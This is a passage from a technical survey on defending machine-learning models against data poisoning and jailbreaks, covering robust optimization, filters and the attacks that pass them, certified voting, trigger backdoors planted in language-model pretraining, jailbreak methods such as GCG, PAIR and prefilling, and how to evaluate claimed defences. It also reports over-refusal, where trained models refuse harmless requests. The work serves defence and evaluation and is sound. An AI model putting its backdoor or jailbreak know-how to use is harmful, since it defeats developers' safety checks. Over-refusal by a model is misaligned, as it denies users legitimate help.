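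Their compromise, DORO, sorts each batch of examples by loss, ignores the share ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. One form of DRO they use is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the share α of the data with the highest losses. Suppose we add a fifth example with a loss of 3. Plain CVaR with α = 20% trains only on the example with a loss of 5. DORO with ε = 20% and α = 25% drops that example and trains on the worst quarter of the other four, which is the example with a loss of 3. Trimming alone would give the example with a loss of 3 no more weight than the easy ones.

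This works if the false examples have the highest losses and the rare honest ones have the next highest. With the original four losses, DORO drops the example with a loss of 5 and has nothing left to emphasize, so if that example is honest, it is lost, as it is with trimming. The defender also has to guess ε. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group was highest at ε = 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered it.

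The CelebA task was to tell whether a person had blond hair. For the worst of 16 overlapping groups, accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with the CVaR version of DORO. For detecting abuse in a set of online comments, the corresponding figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and final models using validation data with known groups, which a developer may not have. The outliers in these tests also occurred naturally, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

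Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that nobody has proved that DORO's training procedure comes close to the best solution. They offer a method with a proof, for linear models with losses such as the hinge or logistic loss. To protect against changes in the data after training, it uses the version of DRO based on average Wasserstein distance. For these models, the worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights, so the algorithm doesn't need an inner search over distributions. The ordinary loss is still computed from data corrupted before training, so the method also uses robust statistics. Wherever the algorithm needs an average over the inputs to update the weights, it uses an estimate that a few extreme points can't move far. The resulting error bound grows in proportion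 to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles it.

### Filters, and the attacks that pass them

A more common defence is to remove suspicious examples and then train normally. Steinhardt and colleagues worked out how much damage an attacker can still do to a linear classifier. Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts. The attacker chooses poisoned examples from F, the defender then chooses θ, and the resulting loss is at most

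min over θ of { average loss on the clean data + ε · max over (x, y) in F of L(θ, x, y) }

This is an upper limit because the attacker now moves second, after seeing θ, which can only help the attacker. The expression is also a robust optimization problem, with F as the uncertainty set. To solve it, a program repeatedly finds the most damaging example that the filter would accept and adjusts θ in response. These examples form an actual attack, so the program produces both an upper limit on the damage and a demonstration of how much is achievable. The defender uses robust optimization only to measure how good the filter is, not to train the model.

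The certificate is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important honest examples. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that discards examples far from the true centre of their class. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even when the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, because they contain many irrelevant words that an attacker can use. Adding 3% poisoned data to the reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%.

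A real filter has to estimate the true centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poisoned data, the attacker could shift these estimates and raise the error on 1s and 7s to 40%, far above the 7% limit for the ideal filter. With up to 5% poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks.

The same three researchers then attacked a wider range of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, considered five, which judge an example by:

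- its distance from the centre of its class
- its distance from that centre along the line joining the two classes
- its loss
- its distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

Despite these defences, their attacks with 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

The attacker gets past the nearest-neighbour filter by placing the poisoned examples close together, so that each has near neighbours. To get past the loss filter, the attacker first chooses "decoy" parameters that make many mistakes on test data but have a low training loss, then computes poisoned examples that lead training to those parameters. The resulting model fits the poisoned examples, so their loss is low when the defender checks it.

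This defeats the reasoning behind both trimming and DORO. By the end of training, the false examples may have a loss of 1, while the honest example that contradicts them has a loss of 5. Koh and colleagues also warn against relying on a stronger penalty on large weights. The penalty limits each example's influence, but it can make the model more vulnerable, because the model is less able to fit the small group of poisoned points. However, their attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. The filters were also automatic, and a person might have found the poisoned messages odd.

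### Looking at the pull on the parameters

To change a model, poisoned examples have to pull its parameters in some direction. Sever, a method by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, looks for that pull:

1. Train the model normally on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
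4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and start again.

Suppose a model has 100 parameters and 1,000 training examples, of which 30 are poisoned. Each example's gradient has length 10. The clean gradients point in random directions, so a typical one has a component of about 1 in any given direction, while the poisoned gradients all point the same way. A filter based on gradient length cannot separate the two groups. A filter can separate them if it scores each example by the squared component of its gradient in the direction the poisoned gradients share, because the poisoned examples then score close to 100 and a typical clean example scores about 1.

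Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error from a share ε of arbitrary outliers grows with √ε and doesn't depend on the number of parameters, provided the honest gradients don't vary too widely. They tested their defence, Sever, on spam classification using Koh and colleagues' attack program, trying many settings and reporting the worst result for each defence. With 1% poisoned data, Sever's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other filters. The error without poison was 3%.

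With 3% poisoned data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Sever missed some poisoned messages because the model classified them correctly at first, so they had zero hinge loss and no gradient. It could detect them only after removing other poisoned messages. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% on the six attacks that had caused the high errors. This is a fairly strong test, but the attack program was designed to get past other filters, and an attacker who targets Sever's score might do better. The defender in these tests also knew ε and used it to decide how many examples to remove.

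Sever isn't robust optimization, because it doesn't train against a worst case. It belongs to robust statistics, like trimming.

### Adversarial training on poisoned images

Filtering is little use when the attacker alters every training image slightly and leaves the labels correct. No example is false, and removing all the altered ones would leave nothing to train on. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, defend against this attack with ordinary adversarial training on the poisoned set, and they have a short argument for why it should work. If the attacker has moved an image by at most the perturbation budget, the original is within the same distance of the poisoned version. A model trained for every image within that distance is therefore trained for the original too:

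average loss on the original images ≤ average worst-case loss around the poisoned images

The tests used CIFAR-10, six kinds of poison, and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. The accuracies below are for unaltered test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Each image pushed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
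| Each image made easier to classify | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, pushing towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, making the class easier | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |
| Changes generated by an earlier, much slower attack | 15.76% | 82.84% |

The random patterns take a few seconds to make, yet they reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to the level of guessing. The network learns to recognize the pattern that goes with each class instead of the objects, so it fails on test images, which don't contain the patterns. Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy, but it lowers accuracy by more than nine points when there is no attack. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helps.

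This defence is robust optimization in the strict sense, because it applies the formula of Mądry and colleagues unchanged to the poisoned data. The accuracy it guarantees is much lower than the accuracy measured in experiments. If a network withstands attack on half of the poisoned images, the inequality guarantees only 50% accuracy on the originals. The guarantee also requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, and it doesn't cover false labels or newly added examples.

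It does not cover backdoors either. An attacker plants a backdoor by teaching the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker or an odd phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Tao and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors worse. In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues proposed a version of adversarial training aimed at backdoors and at attacks on particular images. It generates poisoned examples during training and inserts them into the batches to make the network less sensitive to them. The inner problem is then to find damaging training data instead of damaging inputs, and the protection again depends on how well the simulated attack matches the real one.

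### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach limits how much any one training example can affect the prediction. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and returns the answer that gets the most votes from the models. Each poisoned example is in only one group, so it can change only one vote, provided that adding an example doesn't move others between groups.

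Suppose 35 of 50 models predict "spam", 10 predict "not spam" and 5 predict other labels. At worst, each poisoned example changes one vote from "spam" to "not spam", which reduces the lead by two. So k poisoned examples cannot change the winning label if its lead is at least 2k + 1. Here the lead is 25, so k can be at most 12. After 12 poisoned examples the vote could be 23 to 22, and a thirteenth could reverse it.

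The rule holds however the attacker designs the poison, even if some of the 50 groups already contain it. In that case, the rule guarantees only that 12 further changes won't alter the present answer, which may already be wrong. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. The guarantee covers the worst case, but the models are trained normally, so this method isn't robust optimization either.

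Limiting the number of poisoned examples may be unrealistic when an attacker can add more by opening new accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on how long the attack lasts. The method trains one model per period, such as a month, using only recent data, and takes a majority vote among the latest models. If each model uses two months of data, a three-month attack can affect at most four models, no matter how many examples the attacker adds. Changing four votes can reduce the winning class's lead by at most eight, so a lead of nine guarantees that the attack cannot change the prediction. This guarantee requires that the attacker cannot forge dates, which is plausible if the company collecting the data records when it first received each item.

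### How few documents it takes to poison a language model

Developers pretrain language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount to write and get into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

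Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

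The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

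These results show a weakness in bounds stated in terms of ε. Such a bound limits the average loss on honest data, which almost never contains the trigger, so the bound can be small even when the backdoor works. For the largest model, ε is about 0.0000016, which would make any bound proportional to √ε look excellent.

Training separate models on separate parts of the text and combining their outputs by vote would address this directly, but it would be expensive. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 separately pretrained models. Fewer might be enough in practice. If the 250 documents were spread evenly over 20 models, each would train on only 12 or 13, well below the 100 that failed to poison a model. But each model would also train on only a twentieth of the text.

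Souly and colleagues tested attacks, not defences, and the backdoors they planted during pretraining were simple. In a separate experiment, they used a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They didn't test whether a pretraining backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally add, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

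### Preference labels that may be wrong

Part of that later training uses people's preferences between two replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, each training example is a pair of replies with a label marking the better one. The margin m is the amount training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, minus the amount it has raised that of the rejected one. DPO minimizes the logistic loss of this margin. A flipped label reverses the sign of m, so that example trains the model to favour the worse reply.

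If labels are flipped at random with a known probability ρ, the defender can correct for it. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed this loss in 2024:

[ (1 − ρ) · (loss with the label as given) − ρ · (loss with the label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ρ)

Suppose a label has a ρ = 0.2 chance of being flipped, and a pair's true margin is 1. The DPO loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.02 with the correct label and 1.65 with the flipped one. Weighted by the 80% chance of a correct label and the 20% chance of a flipped one, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the DPO loss with the correct label.

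This method corrects an average and doesn't consider a worst case, so it isn't robust optimization. It also assumes that labels are flipped at random. Suppose an attacker reverses every label on one political topic and none elsewhere. The overall flip rate may still be well below 20%, but the correction assumes that most labels on that topic are right when all of them are wrong.

Junkang Wu and colleagues, also in 2024, presented a variant of DPO as distributionally robust optimization. Its loss is −τ times the logarithm of the average of e^(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair. This is the log-mean-exp of the KL case with both signs reversed, so pairs with high loss get less weight instead of more. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 and a temperature τ of 2, the last pair's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.04. In the terms of Blanchet and colleagues, the method is optimistic. It is a gradual form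 of trimming, so it shares trimming's weakness of also playing down honest but unusual preferences.

### Certifying generated text

Voting is harder to apply to generated text than to labels, because changing one token alters everything that follows. A reply can also be worded in many harmless ways, so a guarantee that no word will change is often stricter than necessary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies both stability, which means the attacker can't change the text, and validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text.

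Validity is usually easier to guarantee. Suppose the 50 models in the 35 to 10 vote are choosing the next token, and the harmful token has no votes. Thirteen poisoned examples could be enough to change the winner, but the harmful token would need 18 to win, which would leave the former leader with 17 votes. The choice of token is therefore certified as valid against up to 17 poisoned examples. For longer texts, the models vote on each token in turn, and the guarantee for the whole text is the lowest number certified for any of its tokens.

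Ghitu and Wicker applied this defence to an assistant that chooses a software tool for each request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about a billion parameters on each group. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would be a more informative comparison. On one graphics processor, a reply took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel could remove most of the delay.

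The guarantees were much weaker for preference training. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of preferences into 20 groups and used DPO to train models with one to four billion parameters on them. Simple voting certified the first six tokens of a reply on average against one poisoned example, but less than one token against nine. The guarantees for validity were stronger, covering 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens against nine.

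The ensembles did far better against a real attack than these guarantees suggest. When the attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen name, such as Tesla, the attack succeeded against single models up to 48.9% of the time. Voting reduced this rate to below 6% in every case. No certificate covers an attack of that size, so these results are evidence only about this one known attack.

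All the voting models also start as copies of the same pretrained model. If an attacker plants a backdoor during pretraining, every copy inherits it, and they may all vote for the attacker's answer.

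## Testing whether the robustness is real

Few defences come with a certificate of robustness. The evidence for the rest is that certain attacks failed, which can happen because the model is robust or because the attacks were weak. Researchers have repeatedly judged models robust after testing them only with weak attacks.

### A test procedure

A tester first writes down what the attacker knows and can do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what an attacker might be given: the model's design and parameters, the training method and data, any random choices the model makes while running, and query access. They think a convincing test should give the attacker at least the design, the training method and query access. The tester also limits how much the attacker may change an image or, for text, usually how many attempts the attacker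 gets. These details make the developer's claim specific enough for someone else to refute.

The tester then needs attacks from families that the developer didn't use in training. The networks trained on FGSM in 2017 would have looked excellent in a test that used only FGSM. The attacks should also be adaptive, meaning that they are designed by someone who knows how the finished defence works and has looked for its weak points. If the developer changes the defence in response, the search has to start again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks had defeated all 12 language-model defences it examined, most with success rates above 90%. Automated attacks alone may not be enough. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers between them succeeded every time.

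An attack's success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests may never work. The tester should therefore run repeated attempts, instead of extrapolating from the success rate of one, and plot the success rate against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, an attacker who kept trying would succeed more often than the test shows.

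A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also compares the defended and undefended models on ordinary tasks. These include harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, to measure over-refusal. If a defence cuts compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 5% but raises refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 30%, the model may have learned to refuse anything that contains an alarming word.

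### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the damaging inputs. Gradient-based attacks then fail and the model looks robust, but a different attack can still fool it.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, is an example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Because 0.67 gives the same row, a tiny change to the image usually has no effect, and the gradient is zero or undefined. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with an attack that didn't depend on the missing gradient. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%.

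They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with white-box access, but seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, and their results held up.

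Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has every option that a black-box attacker has.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing finds damaging changes where a gradient attack finds none.
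- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the developers' own white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. But the absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, even though it doesn't describe every case of masking.

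Poorly chosen attack settings can also make a weak model look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings, three of them gradient-based. A model passes on an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four. One network tested had accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the individual attacks, but passed on only 18.5% of the images. Its developers had reported 52.4%.

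Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that make no random choices. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 points for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points on CIFAR-10. More recent adversarially trained networks also show small differences between attacks. The four ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues used were 1.6 to 4.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

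AutoAttack made results comparable, so RobustBench can rank models by them. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for any new defence, not the strongest possible attack. It doesn't adapt to the defence being tested, and it applies only to classifiers, with a limit on how much the attack can change the input. No similarly reliable automated test exists for language models.

### Measuring what an attack costs

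Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not increase robustness by slowing an attacker down, even if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead follow computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it. They count the arithmetic operations used by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the automated judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. They then plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average number of operations per request.

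The main test used 200 harmful requests, at most ten attempts at each, and ten repetitions with different random choices. The attacks included the gradient-based GCG and one based on stock templates, which needs far less computation. The table shows how many trillions of operations it took for half the requests to succeed, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Model | GCG | Templates |
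|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), before instruction training | 59 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| after training on example replies | not reached (31%) | 52 (50%) |
| after DPO | 521 (52%) | 41 (67%) |
| after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 (81%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 23 (94%) |

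Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after training on example replies, and later training stages undid part of that protection. A developer who tests only an intermediate version could therefore overestimate the safety of the released model.

GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, but the largest also has about 15 times as many parameters and takes correspondingly more computation to run. Most of the extra computation therefore reflects the model's size rather than greater resistance to attack. Howe and colleagues corrected for this, but Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't. For the template attack, the judge's computation also distorts the comparison, because it stays much the same whatever the size of the target.

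Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of which had extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The extra training lowered the template attack's success rate slightly, from 86% to 83%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Testing only attacks like those used in training would not have revealed this increase.

The absolute compute figures are doubtful. The study's formula gives about 30 trillion operations for the judge to read one text of the stated length, more than several of the totals in the table. "Not reached" is also weak evidence of safety, because ten steps are very few for GCG, which usually runs for 500 according to Nasr and colleagues. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no adaptive attacks, relied on an automated judge, and left out practical factors such as memory and delay. The largest model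 had about 8 billion parameters.

The computing time these attacks need would deter almost nobody. The GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Comparing computing times helps a defender choose between defences, but the defender can rely on them for protection only if an attack would cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

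### Small samples

Testing language models is expensive, so tests often use few cases. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven attacks succeeded in a test of 80 tasks, a rate of 8.75%. A different set of 80 tasks might have given five successes or ten.

The usual 95% interval for a success rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from 2.6% to 14.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for k successes is

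( k + z²/2 ± z·√( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For seven successes in 80 tasks, this gives (8.92 ± 5.31)/83.84, or about 4% to 17%. The true rate could plausibly be about twice the measured 8.75%.

The usual formula fails when no attack succeeds, because p = 0 gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester were certain. Suppose an attacker fails in all 40 cases of a jailbreak test. If the true success rate were 7.2%, the chance of 40 failures would be 0.928⁴⁰, or 5%, so the result is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 cases without a success.

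These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Cases that share a user task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the uncertainty larger. The intervals also apply only to the attack the tester ran. A stronger attack could have a success rate far above the upper limit.

### Errors by automated judges

A test with hundreds of attempts per request produces far more answers than people can read, so most testers use a program, often another language model, to judge which attacks succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such judges with the majority view of three people on 596 answers. The majority labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers the judge flags. The last column gives the success rate each judge would have reported.

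| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A developer who used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge could have reported, based on the same answers, that the model was very safe. The three general-purpose judges are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger ones may do better.

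Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, whose 53% becomes 44%, but it does nothing about harmful answers that a judge misses. The full correction is

true success rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Both figures have to come from answers like those in the test, because judges are less accurate on unfamiliar material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialized judges did little better than chance. The comparison is harsh because another judge had already flagged all the answers, which removed easy cases such as flat refusals. It also can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed.

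False alarms inflate the measured success rate most when the attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will report a success for about 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never complies. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that relies on very many attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for precision.

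A human audit can expose these errors. The auditors read a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, then calculate the judge's precision and recall. Reading only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but no misses. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that their benchmark's word-matching rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because the word it searched for appeared inside a longer one. Adding more judges can't safely replace an audit, because Schwinn and colleagues found some kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

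### A checklist for reading a claimed defence

- Does the claim state the attacker's access, the allowed changes and the number of attempts?
- Did anyone design an attack against the finished defence, using methods absent from its training?
- Does the same attack work well on the undefended model? If not, its failure against the defence means little.
- For a classifier, does the attack always succeed once the size limit is removed?
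- Had the success rate levelled off by the last attempt?
- How many independent cases were there, and what is the upper end of the interval?
- Who or what decided that an attack had succeeded, and did people check a sample of those decisions?
- How much did performance on ordinary tasks fall, and how many more harmless requests did the model refuse?

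## Hardening a language model against jailbreaks

A classifier gives one label, which is right or wrong, but a language model can comply with a harmful request in countless different wordings. A developer can't list them all, so each training example pairs a harmful request, x, with one harmful answer, h, and a refusal, r. For a question about building a bomb, h might begin "Sure, here is how", and r might be "Sorry, I can't do that". The developer also collects ordinary prompts, u, with good answers, a. Adversarial training then becomes

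min over θ of { average of [ log p(h | x + δ*) − log p(r | x + δ*) ] − average of log p(a | u) }

where p(h | x) is the probability that the model writes h in reply to x. The inner problem is to find δ*, the change in the uncertainty set S that makes the harmful answer most likely.

Researchers call log p(h) the away term, because training moves the model away from the harmful answer, and −log p(r) the toward term. Suppose the model gives h a probability of 0.2 and r a probability of 0.5. The two terms add up to ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the sum rises to 1.79, and the next parameter update is meant to lower it.

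A model that refused every prompt would do extremely well on both terms. The utility term, −log p(a | u), is meant to prevent this, but it directly rewards good answers only on the prompts the developer collected. The model may still refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which is why over-refusal is such a common side effect of jailbreak training.

The main methods differ in what they let the attacker change. Three date from 2024 and are now mostly baselines for newer work.

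### Searching over real text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents 510 harmful requests for testing models and a training method called R2D2. R2D2's attacker uses the GCG search to add real tokens to the request. One GCG search against a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, far too long to repeat for every training example.

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them gradually, an idea borrowed from "free" adversarial training for images. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Each step takes 40 rounds of GCG, whereas full 500-round searches for all eight prompts would take 4,000. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics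 processors.

GCG attacks succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's replies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that the model over-refused severely. It refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Standard knowledge tests missed the problem because they leave out the chat template, the markers that signal a conversation,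 and the model rarely refused without it.

### Moving the embeddings instead

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with perturbations of the token embeddings. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), lets the attacker move the vector of each token in the request by up to ε, which they set at 5–10% of the average length of a token's vector. The inner problem then takes ten gradient steps, much like PGD on an image. Finding one attack requires 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

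The away term has to be limited because log p(h) has no lower bound. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the term by 2.3, even though the answer was already very unlikely. CAT weakens the away and toward terms once they pass set thresholds. R2D2 instead uses −log(1 − p(h)), which is close to zero when p(h) is 0.01. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried that version but couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful.

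A variant called CAPO does without the ordinary prompts. It uses the margin m from DPO, with the refusal as the preferred reply and the harmful answer as the rejected one. CAPO measures the new model's probabilities under attack and the original model's without one, then minimizes

(m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2, which is reached when the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has grown by a factor of e², about 7.4. The loss rises again if the margin exceeds the target, which helps keep the model from learning to refuse everything.

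Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 HarmBench requests. On Zephyr-7B, the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time after CAT training and 40% after R2D2 training. A small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks on every request, though with only 40 requests, an attack's true success rate could still be about 7%. A Gemma model trained with CAPO but without any attacks gained no robustness, so CAPO's robustness on that model depended on the inner search. Training with a single large attack step gave about as much robustness as ten smaller ones, but reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

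### Attacks inside the model, and mixtures

Latent adversarial training applies the attack deeper in the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces vectors called activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the attacker perturb the embeddings and the activations at four evenly spaced layers. They expected the deeper layers to represent more abstract ideas, so that training there might weaken the harmful behaviour itself and not just the response to certain words.

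The baseline is refusal training, which uses the away and toward terms but no attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With latent and embedding attacks |
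|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction in attack success on every attack except PAIR. This differs from what Xhonneux and colleagues found on Gemma, so how much the worst-case search helps seems to depend on the model and the data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated judge may have counted many failed attacks as successes, and they could still jailbreak the final model by hand.

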